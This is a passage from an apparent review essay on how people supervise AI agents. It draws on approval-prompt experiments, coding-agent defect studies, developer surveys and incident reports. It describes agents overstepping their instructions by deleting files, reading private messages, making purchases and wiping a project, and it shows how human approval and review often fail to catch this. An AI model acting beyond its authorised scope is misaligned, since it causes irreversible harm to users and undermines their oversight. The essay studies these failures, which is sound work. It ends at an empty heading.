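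Nineteen of the 35 people who wrote rules joined late, when Yan recruited for that group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. The result does not depend on them, since the gaps were slightly larger without them, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. The uneven groups in the original sample are more puzzling. Only 16 people wrote rules, against 34 and 44 in the other groups, which would rarely happen by chance if each design was equally likely. Perhaps some people left when they reached the extra step of writing rules. If so, those who stayed may have been less wary than the other groups from the start.

 

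Participants who had to approve or reject each action rejected 5.9% of the required actions and 59.6% of the oversteps. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, so they could evidently tell the two apart fairly well. But d′ treats every approved overstep as an error, and some participants may have recognized that an action wasn't required and wanted it anyway.

Automated review made the prompts more informative: seven in ten concerned an overstep, compared with seven in 18 for people asked to approve everything. In the alarm experiments, people responded more readily when more of the alarms were true. Here, the better-targeted prompts did not lead people to block more, perhaps because nobody told them how often a prompt meant an overstep.

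### Lapse or change of mind

Participants treated one overstep very differently from the other six. The table shows how often they approved each when asked.

| Overstep, in rough order of appearance | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
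| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

*Only people whose rule was "ask" saw the prompt, so these figures cover 23 to 31 people.

It is debatable whether the airport call was overreach. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that, in agency law, an agent has implied authority to do whatever it "reasonably understands" the task to need. The trip did not strictly need the call, but a human assistant would rarely get into trouble for making it. Excluding the call raises the blocking rate from 60% to 68% for people who approved everything, and from 54% to 60% under automated review.

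The assistant also asked before most of these oversteps, unlike Emily's agent, which archived and deleted her emails before she knew. A user who says yes to a lounge pass has authorised it, and saying yes was a lapse only if the user would not stand by it on reflection.

In Yan's study, participants first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do in similar situations. Because they could also choose "ask me first", "never" was a firm answer. Rule-writers who had answered "never" later approved the matching overstep in 24 of 56 cases, or 43%. In the other 112 matched cases, rule-writers approved 70%. Their earlier preferences clearly had some influence, but they often went against them when faced with a concrete request.

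Some of those reversals may have been sensible. Someone could reject optional purchases in general and then decide that $12 is a fair price for insurance. It is less clear what new information in the request to read private messages would change someone's mind. Participants who approved everything took about eight seconds per decision on average, enough to read one sentence, so reflex is unlikely to explain most of the approvals. At the end, participants marked each action that had run as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Those answers would be the most direct evidence of regret, but the paper does not report them.

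People may also approve an extra action because they wrongly think the task needs it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 Americans which data an imagined assistant would need for various tasks, and then whether they would let it have that data. Some requests included data the task did not need. Participants shared such data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. Misjudging the task therefore seems to explain many unwise approvals, though far from all.

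Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A prompt could include the label "you did not ask for this", which would correct the mistaken belief and leave the user free to accept. Yan's prompts had no such label, so its effect is unknown.

People do not always welcome unrequested help, even when it might be useful. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments using written scenarios, with 761 and 571 participants. In the first, people imagined preparing a client presentation and either asking ChatGPT or a colleague for help or being offered it. Unrequested help threatened their sense of competence more than help they had asked for, and people who felt threatened were less willing to accept it or use the AI again. The second experiment found no significant difference between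 an AI that offered help and one that helped without offering first. Having a flight confirmed reflects little on the traveller's abilities, so Yan's participants had less reason to feel threatened than someone whose agent rewrites their report.

### Rules that put off the decision

The main reason the standing rules did not block more is that most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Of the remaining rules, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

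The 35 rule-writers faced 245 oversteps in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them by hand, which was most of the 148 oversteps that ran.

Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Even participants with a consistent preference often declined to make it a rule. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "never" to both earlier questions about a category, or "do it automatically" to both. Participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases, and chose "ask" in 10.

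Participants had a good reason to avoid "never" in three of the four categories, which included both required actions and oversteps. A rule against spending money would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. Every action involving private information that day was an overstep, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything required. Still, 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Keeping the choice open was understandable, since they could not have known in advance which actions the day would require.

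People may commit more readily when they are deciding about a concrete case. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants gave a standing answer to 45% of requests, choosing "always" for 34% and "never" for 11%. By comparison, 19% of Yan's rules settled the answer in advance, although the two studies differed in many other ways. Deciding from concrete cases also has a risk. Participants gave permanent access to 30% of the data that they wrongly believed the task needed.

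The same study offers some weak evidence that overreach makes people stricter. The share of participants who answered "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79% when requests included unnecessary data, even though only a quarter of the questions contained such data and people therefore had fewer chances to give that answer. But they were reacting to the excessive requests themselves, so the result does not show that they became stricter about later requests.

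It is unclear why Yan's rule-writers approved 67% of the prompts they saw, compared with 40% for people asked to approve every action. The rule-writers saw a selected set of prompts, but selection cannot account for the gap, because 60% of oversteps still ran when automatic outcomes are counted as the person's own decisions. Perhaps people who had spent half a minute writing rules felt that the main safeguard was in place and treated the prompts as a formality. The designs also differed in the number and timing of prompts, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

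Participants' ratings did not reflect the weaker protection. They reported high control under all three designs, and their ratings of control, effort and understanding did not differ reliably between designs. With groups this small, the study could have missed moderate differences. Even so, a company that surveyed its users about control would probably not have discovered that one design let through 50% more oversteps than another.

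### From the first overstep to the seventh

Supervisors should block more of the later oversteps if they are growing more vigilant, and fewer if they are becoming exhausted. Yan does not report blocking rates by position, but the approval rates and the order of the actions allow a rough comparison. Among people who reviewed every action, blocking rose from 12% for the first overstep to 65% for the second, then stayed between 65% and 79% through the seventh.

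The Berlin experiments would predict this jump if the airport call had served as a first warning. One would also expect it if people simply liked the call and disliked the insurance. Yan used two orders for the day, but only the timesheet and the bank transactions swapped places. The airport call was always the first overstep and the private messages always the last, so even with the individual records, one could not separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

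The session was also too short to test for fatigue. It took about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, and participants spent only about two minutes on decisions. Anthropic's testers had their lowest catch rate after 50 or more prompts, but these participants saw at most 18.

Seven oversteps in 18 actions is a rate of 39%, far higher than an ordinary user is likely to see. The overall benchmark rates were lower, even though they counted whole tasks rather than single actions. Someone who sees an overstep every few minutes has reason to stay suspicious, but a single one among hundreds of routine actions is easier to miss. Participants also had no other work to do, and people in the flight simulator monitored well under that condition.

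The low stakes probably had the opposite effect. The money, messages and bank records were fictional, and no approval caused harm, so participants had little reason to refuse and no chance to learn from a mistake. A version of the study that shuffled the order of the seven oversteps, and gave some participants only one before giving everyone the same final test, would come close to the missing experiment.

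## Checking a coding agent's work after it has visibly failed

Yan's study could not show whether an early overstep changes how people handle a later one, because its events came in a nearly fixed order. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied the order in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had programmers check the work of a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly, and measured how often the programmers caught a hidden fault before or after that failure. The agent made coding mistakes rather than exceeding its instructions, but the results still bear on how people supervise an agent after seeing it fail.

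### Faults that pass the checks

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks, which the code had to pass before they could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

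The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, passed the checks despite a defect in another, and failed the checks in the third, where a comment pointed out the problem. The order differed between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds.

In one task, the code had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The silent defect was that the code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the total should have been zero, but the code gave $50. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although that is a sensible test. The participant had to try a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

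People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Nine of 12 fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling defect that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### One task later

| When the silent defect came | People | Silent defects | Fixed |
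|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round's visible failure | 18 | 36 | 14 (39%) |
| Straight after it | 12 | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| After it, with one correct task between | 6 | 11 | 1 (9%) |

Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it, so seeing a failure seemed to make no difference overall. However, the 40% combines two very different rates.

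The published counts are off by one, since 40% of 35 is 14 and the last two rows add up to 13. The missing success probably belongs in the middle row, because with 13 of 24 there, a standard test of the difference between the two rows gives the paper's p-value of 0.023. The published 12 of 24 gives 0.027, so the correction would barely change the result.

A real but short-lived effect could explain why the overall comparison shows no difference. If a visible failure raised the catch rate from 39% to 50% for one task only, the average for the 35 later tasks would be about 47%, which an experiment this small could not reliably distinguish from 39%.

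Fading alertness should only return people to where they started, however, so it does not explain why the figure fell far below that, to 9%. To produce that drop, the correct task would have to make people less careful than they were before the failure. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that apparent success restores trust. Someone who has just checked a solution and found nothing wrong may conclude that the trouble is over, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

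Chance could plausibly explain the difference. If the true catch rate were 39% in both groups and every attempt were independent, 24 attempts would produce 12 or more successes about one time in five, and 11 attempts would produce one or none about one time in 30. The evidence that a failure makes people more alert is therefore weak. The contrast depends mostly on six people who did badly, and a few weak programmers among them could have had the same effect. When Dissanayake and colleagues allowed for each person contributing two tasks, the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.046), and they call it "suggestive rather than conclusive".

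The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for each task's average catch rate (p = 0.020), and the adjustment is more credible because two of the tasks appeared in both groups. But people who had a correct task between the failure and the silent defect always met the defect last in the round. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes participants who checked intermediate results early in a session but less in the second half, as they tired or rushed to finish. Some of the people who met the silent defect straight after the failure also met it last in the round. Comparing only them with the people who had a correct task in between would have been fairer, but the paper that compared the groups does not report their results separately.

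Another experiment shows that such a carry-over can be an artefact. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their own estimates. They did so in 10.7% of tasks that followed an apparently obvious AI mistake and 22.0% of other tasks. The difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance, once the analysis compared each person with their own average and adjusted for the round and the recommendation. Dissanayake and colleagues could not make this within-person comparison because no participant met a silent defect both straight after a failure and after a gap in the same round.

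The overall comparison might also hide a lasting effect. Everyone had seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second, so half of the silent defects in the "before" row went to people who already knew that the agent could fail.

A driving-simulator study offers some independent support for a short-lived effect. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people ride in a simulated car that drove itself while they were free to watch YouTube. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Among 19 people who experienced this early in the drive, attention to the road rose at the first failure and fell as quickly when the car resumed normal driving. By the end they were watching the road no more than at the start, though their trust took longer to recover.

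The Berlin experiments showed the opposite pattern: participants kept checking after their trust had recovered. One possible reason is that a driver can notice a swerve while watching a video, but a wrong diagnosis looks like a right one until someone checks it. In the programming study, the automatic checks caught every visible failure, so participants could reasonably have learned that the checks work. That lesson would mislead them when they looked for a fault that the checks had missed.

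### Feeling vigilant, acting vigilant and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault.

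Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they missed. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in an experiment where 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The programmers correctly accepted 74% of the valid assertions but recognised only 49% of the faulty ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.6, so the programmers could barely tell the two apart. Poor explanations of the assertions made them more confident than no explanation did.

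Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues judged their effort more accurately than their success. Sixteen of them caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But people who gave higher ratings overall did not necessarily check more than people who gave lower ones. A company could therefore learn something when a user reports checking less than usual, but little from comparing different users' ratings.

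Extra checking did not guarantee that people fixed the defect either. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. In 23 of these, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. People overlooked that evidence in five cases, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four. They fixed it in the remaining 26, and in two more cases through other checks.

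On-screen activity was a poor guide to whether people caught a defect. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, and gaze did not do so reliably.

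### After seeing their results

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed many more silent defects.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did an extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
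| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People checked no more often in the second round, but their checks seem to have been more specific. They also recognised the defect more often once they had exposed it, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. After adjustment for the task, only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, so the increase in specific checks could be due to chance.

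Seeing their results may have caused the improvement, but every participant saw them, so there is no comparison group. Practice on three tasks and the experience of a visible failure could also explain it. Some participants may have learned more about the experiment than about the agent. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and a trap is much more likely in an experiment than in ordinary work. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so people got better at catching faults without getting much better at knowing when they had missed one.

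*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that feedback matters, because it compared people with and without it. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the right answer after each discussion, they came to follow a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. So people did not work out from the conversations alone that the AI was unreliable.

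Few experiments could have detected such learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI. Participants found out how their decisions had turned out in only six of them. The researchers also analyzed other experiments and found that people and AI performed better together when participants received such feedback.

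Feedback can also have lasting effects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. A short run with frequent targets and feedback made them more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. They had lowered their threshold for reporting a target, which doesn't necessarily mean their judgement had improved. The same could be true of the programmers in their second round, because Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people wrongly "corrected" good code.

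### From faulty code to unauthorised acts

A silent defect resembles an overstep that the agent does not mention, because in both cases the work looks finished and the person has to decide to look more closely without being warned. High confidence and a record of routine checks are probably no better evidence that someone would catch an overstep, such as an extra deletion, than that they would catch a defect, such as a missing refund.

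Finding faulty code and finding unauthorised changes require different checks. Running billing code with a refund can reveal a fault in the code, but no test of the billing code would show that the agent had also changed an unrelated file. To find such a change, the user has to compare everything the agent did with what the request authorised. This could be easier than finding a subtle bug if the agent supplies a complete list of its changes, but nearly impossible without one.

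Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The agent had gone beyond the requested scope in 10.2% of the episodes and written faulty code in 17.8%, and some episodes involved both. Where the logs showed how an episode ended, developers had taken over the repair in 13.3% of the overreach cases, compared with 5.5% overall. This is probably because undoing extra work is easier than explaining what to undo.

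Tang and colleagues also found that after a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Developers may stay alert after a problem and object more readily, or the agent may repeat its mistakes on the same project. These explanations can't be distinguished from the logs, which include only the problems that developers objected to.

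A visible coding failure may do little to make people check for overreach. The students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in people searching for a rare T or O among other letters. Inserting test items with feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the letter that appeared often in those items. A user who has just repaired the agent's arithmetic may test the next calculation carefully and never look at which files the agent touched.

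A minor overstep also gives users less reason to review the agent's work than the failures in this experiment did. Participants had to deal with a failed check before they could hand over their work, whereas a user can ignore an extra edit and carry on.

Even if noticing an overstep made a user more vigilant during the next task, the benefit would be small unless oversteps came close together. Suppose a user notices a minor overstep in one task out of ten, and serious ones are equally likely to come at any time. Only one serious overstep in ten would come straight after a minor one. If the user caught 50% of those and 39% of the rest, they would catch about 40% overall. The gain would be larger if the same confusing project or vague request led to several oversteps in a row, because the serious one would be more likely to come while the user was still watching closely.

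## How developers supervise agents in daily work

Working developers supervise agents for months on code they are responsible for, while participants in an experiment do so for a few hours at most and then hand back the work. Most of the evidence about working developers comes from surveys and interviews, which record what people say they do but rarely show which problems they catch.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report the survey most directly relevant to overreach. In August and September 2026, they questioned 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them every day. They recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, and discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, rushed, duplicated or otherwise suspect. The sample does not represent developers in general, and it includes nobody who has stopped using agents.

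### Wanting closer control

About half of the developers (51%) said they stepped in because an agent overreached by changing more than they had requested. The only more common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Fewer stepped in because the agent was about to change files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). Developers therefore seem to intervene more often to correct unwanted work than to prevent dangerous actions.

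Developers who stepped in over unrequested changes were also more likely to want the agent to check with them when it departed from the original plan (59%, compared with 34% of the others), as one would expect if small oversteps make people want tighter control. Wu and colleagues tested 70 combinations of a reason for intervening and a point at which developers wanted a check-in. Fourteen were statistically significant, of which nine involved reasons to do with scope and none involved risky commands. If the associations had arisen because some people ticked more boxes than others, they should have been spread more evenly across the reasons.

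However, the survey can't show which came first. A developer who cares a lot about the plan will notice more departures from it, step in more often and want more check-ins, even if no overstep ever changed their mind.

Developers who want agents to check in do not always read the requests carefully. Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard, used by 63% of the developers. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

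Careful code review therefore gives little assurance about oversteps outside the code. If an agent reads a private file or deletes something from a database, the finished code may still look correct. Only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of what their agents did. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) less often approved four sensitive types of action without close review. Diffs may give them something concrete to check, or careful people may tend both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

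One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had found that an agent with full permission sometimes did more than it was asked, creating extra files and editing the README, the document that introduces the project. The developer still often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

Some developers tighten control before the agent starts instead of watching it more closely. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects, then looked for similar patterns in Reddit discussions. Developers put more effort into planning, had other agents do some of the supervising, and turned guidance they kept repeating into reusable material. Someone tired of undoing extra edits might write one instruction against them and watch no more closely than before, a response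 that a survey only about watching would miss.

Developers often choose a method of supervision based on how much effort it takes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Relying on tests this way saves a lot of reading but rarely exposes unrelated changes.

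### What close control costs

Supervision becomes micromanagement when someone controls delegated work so closely that they lose much of the benefit of delegating. A manager who micromanages an employee can end up spending time on decisions the employee could have made, and the employee may lose motivation, stop using their own judgement or leave.

Checking everything an agent does can be a burden for developers. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that approving every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that following the agent's reasoning too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

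Approval requests can quickly use up the time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 10 minutes reviewing the result, which saves 15 minutes. If the agent also asks for approval 40 times, and each request takes 15 seconds to judge, the saving falls to 5 minutes. At 60 requests, no time is saved. Undoing unrequested changes also takes time, so if the agent often oversteps, fewer requests are enough to eliminate the saving.

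Developers seem to consider how much effort supervision takes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. This is a limited form of giving up, since they may use the agent again for the next task. It can also be the right decision, in which case it is not disuse.

Closely supervising a new employee can also pay off over time, because the employee learns from corrections and soon needs fewer. Agents learn from them less reliably. In 56 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent failed to follow a user's instruction. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 of these reports, and in 28 it lost the instruction from its working memory when the software condensed a long session; some reports had both problems. Reusable written guidance saves the developer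 from retyping forgotten instructions, but it helps less when the agent still has an instruction and doesn't follow it.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers only partly reserve their closest control for the most serious work. The researchers asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, from writing documentation to security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while average differences between activities explained only 2.1%. How closely developers control an agent may therefore depend more on personal habit than on what could go wrong. The figures don't prove that developers ignore the stakes, because some of the remaining 70% may come from developers adjusting their control to the activity in their own ways. But developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical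 or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

### How tiring supervision is

Most of the developers (83%) said agents reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The activities most often rated this way were understanding the agent's code (59%), following its changes across files or sessions (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the result was correct and complete (57%).

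Unrequested changes would add to all three because they give the developer more unfamiliar code to read and more places to look. But reviewing can be tiring even when agents do only what they were asked, and the survey did not measure how often each developer's agents overstepped, so its results can't show how much of the strain comes from overreach.

Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was somewhat stronger among those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and the other eight supervision activities showed no significant link. Exhaustion may lead people to approve code they don't understand. Approving such code may also make later supervision harder, because the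 developer then has to keep track of a program they don't know well.

According to the CHI 2026 map's review, *When Help Hurts*, an experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues, had 60 people work on three Python tasks. It compared working without AI to three ways of using the same language model: suggestions that appeared in the code as people typed, a chat window, and structured prompting. Because the model was the same, differences between these three came from how people used it.

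Fan and colleagues also measured verification load, the work of checking and repairing what the AI produced. They estimated it by combining failed runs, the time until the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, their pauses, and how often they switched between activities. The AI reduced workload and helped people finish faster and more accurately. But stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and verification load accounted statistically for part of the rise. The immediate benefit and the growing strain could both be real, as in the survey by Wu and colleagues.

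The measure of verification load has a weakness, however. Someone who is already tired will probably pause more, make more mistakes and take longer to get code running. Fatigue could therefore raise the measured load as well as result from it, and the experiment did not vary checking separately from everything else. The participants also mostly worked for a single session, and the AI could not use other tools, so it could make faulty suggestions but could not change a file or send a message on its own. The result therefore applies more directly to checking an assistant's suggestions than to catching an agent's oversteps.

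People may not notice how much effort this work takes. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 developers tried to understand code with and without AI help. While working, they also responded to a signal they could feel, and slower responses meant they had less attention to spare. Their response times indicated a higher workload with AI, but their own ratings of workload and difficulty did not differ significantly. The study collected over 8,000 response times and far fewer questionnaires, so it may have missed a real difference in how people felt. Still, a developer who feels fine may have less attention left for an unexpected change than they think.

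The best-known evidence on exhaustion covers office workers in general. Researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about what they call "brain fry", which Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. The share ranged from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*.

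Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of those without it. If the errors include failures to catch an AI's mistakes, exhaustion would be causing people to catch fewer of them. But the errors were self-reported, and exhausted people may remember more of their errors.

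The wording of the question makes the 14% hard to interpret. Respondents had to report a feeling and its cause together, so a worker whose headaches come from long hours could still blame the AI. They also reported whether they had ever felt this way, so one bad afternoon counts as much as months of exhaustion. The survey does not follow people over time. BCG also advises companies on introducing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

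It is also unclear how much of the reported oversight involved agents. The Decoder describes direct oversight of agents as the strongest source of strain. But *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as its example of high-oversight work, and an agent completing administrative tasks as its example of work that needs less. An agent that does the filing may well be less tiring to supervise than a chatbot whose every paragraph needs checking, but it may also have more chances to overstep without anyone noticing.

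Exhaustion may not be inevitable. In the survey, workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. The researchers distinguish burnout, which is mainly emotional exhaustion from chronic stress at work, from the mental overload of brain fry. So the same tool might relieve someone of tedious work and still wear them out on days when it produces more than they can check.

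### Careless approval among people who know the risks

Surprisingly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to skip close review. Of the 147 who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such incident or concern.

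The question covered anything a developer was aware of, including practices such as an agent writing passwords into code, and was not limited to whether their own agent had overstepped. The result is therefore about knowledge of risks in general. These developers may have learned that agents misbehave, concluded that reading the prompts will not prevent it, and given up, but at least five other explanations also fit the result.

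Heavy use is the most obvious alternative explanation. People who work with agents all day hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, which could wear down their attention. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, and for where they had been recruited. Before this adjustment, the odds of often approving without close review were 3.0 times as high among people aware of incidents as among those who were not. After it, they were 2.8 times as high, so the measured differences in use explain little of the gap. However, these measures are crude, since one daily user might answer five prompts and another five hundred.

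Heavy use of agents is unlikely to fully explain the difference between developers who are aware of incidents and those who are not. Suppose 85% of developers who run several agents at once often approve something without close review, compared with 35% of other developers, and awareness of incidents has no effect. To produce the observed figures, 70% of the developers aware of incidents would have to run several agents at once, compared with only 16% of those unaware. That imbalance is possible but large.

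The influence could also run the other way. A developer who approves requests without reading them is more likely to have an incident, and so to be aware of one. The survey asked about both at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and the adjustment doesn't address this.

Developers who know more may also have better reasons to skip a prompt. An experienced engineer is likely both to have heard of several incidents and to recognise a harmless command at a glance. For this reason, Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake. In their data, 36% of developers often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review. Fewer, though still 21%, did so when the agent wanted to read secrets or other sensitive files, which may contain passwords.

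The survey gives little sign that developers compensate by protecting themselves in other ways, such as restricting what the agent can reach. More worried developers were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their instructions, but no more likely to use safeguards on the agent. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards either. Some may have shifted their attention from approval prompts to watching the agent work, since experienced users in Anthropic's usage logs both auto-approve and interrupt more often. Wu and colleagues suggest this shift but did not test for it.

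Finally, some people may be more inclined to answer yes, or more candid about their bad habits. The association remained when Wu and colleagues left out 12 respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types of action. This exclusion removes the most mechanical answers but doesn't account for differences in candour.

Approving more freely may have led to more incidents, or the developers may have differed in how much they supervised agents. These explanations seem at least as plausible as developers giving up, and several could be true together. The finding is stronger evidence that knowing about incidents is not enough to make people careful than it is that developers gave up. If such knowledge helps, its effect was too small to outweigh whatever led these developers to approve more freely.

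The interviews by Salerno and colleagues also point to familiarity and deadlines as causes of inattention. One developer was quite concerned about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read any of it. Neither developer blamed a belief that checking was useless.

### What incident reports can show about auto-approval

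Public reports of damage show what can happen once people stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub, where developers report software faults. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of the reports (28%). The researchers say users choose this setting because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. If so, people turned to automatic approval because there were so many prompts, whether or not the actions behind them were oversteps.

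The 28% figure for auto-approval is uninformative unless we know how common the setting was, and the reports don't include how many people used it without trouble. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with prompts bypassed. If the same were true of all the agents in the reports, about 25% of incidents would involve bypassed prompts even if bypassing them made no difference. The two sets of data cover different products and periods, so this comparison doesn't show that auto-approval is harmless. The 28% also isn't a share of the damage, because only 158 of the reports describe incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it did any damage.

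Individual reports show more clearly how a small decision can lead to a serious overstep. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, a minor and sensible task. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 50 of the 290 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. The damage in such cases is often permanent. In 40% of the reports of incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, the user could not recover the data or secrets involved. But people are much more likely to report a lost project than an unnecessary edit, so we can't use these reports to estimate how often minor oversteps precede serious ones.

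### Helplessness and resignation

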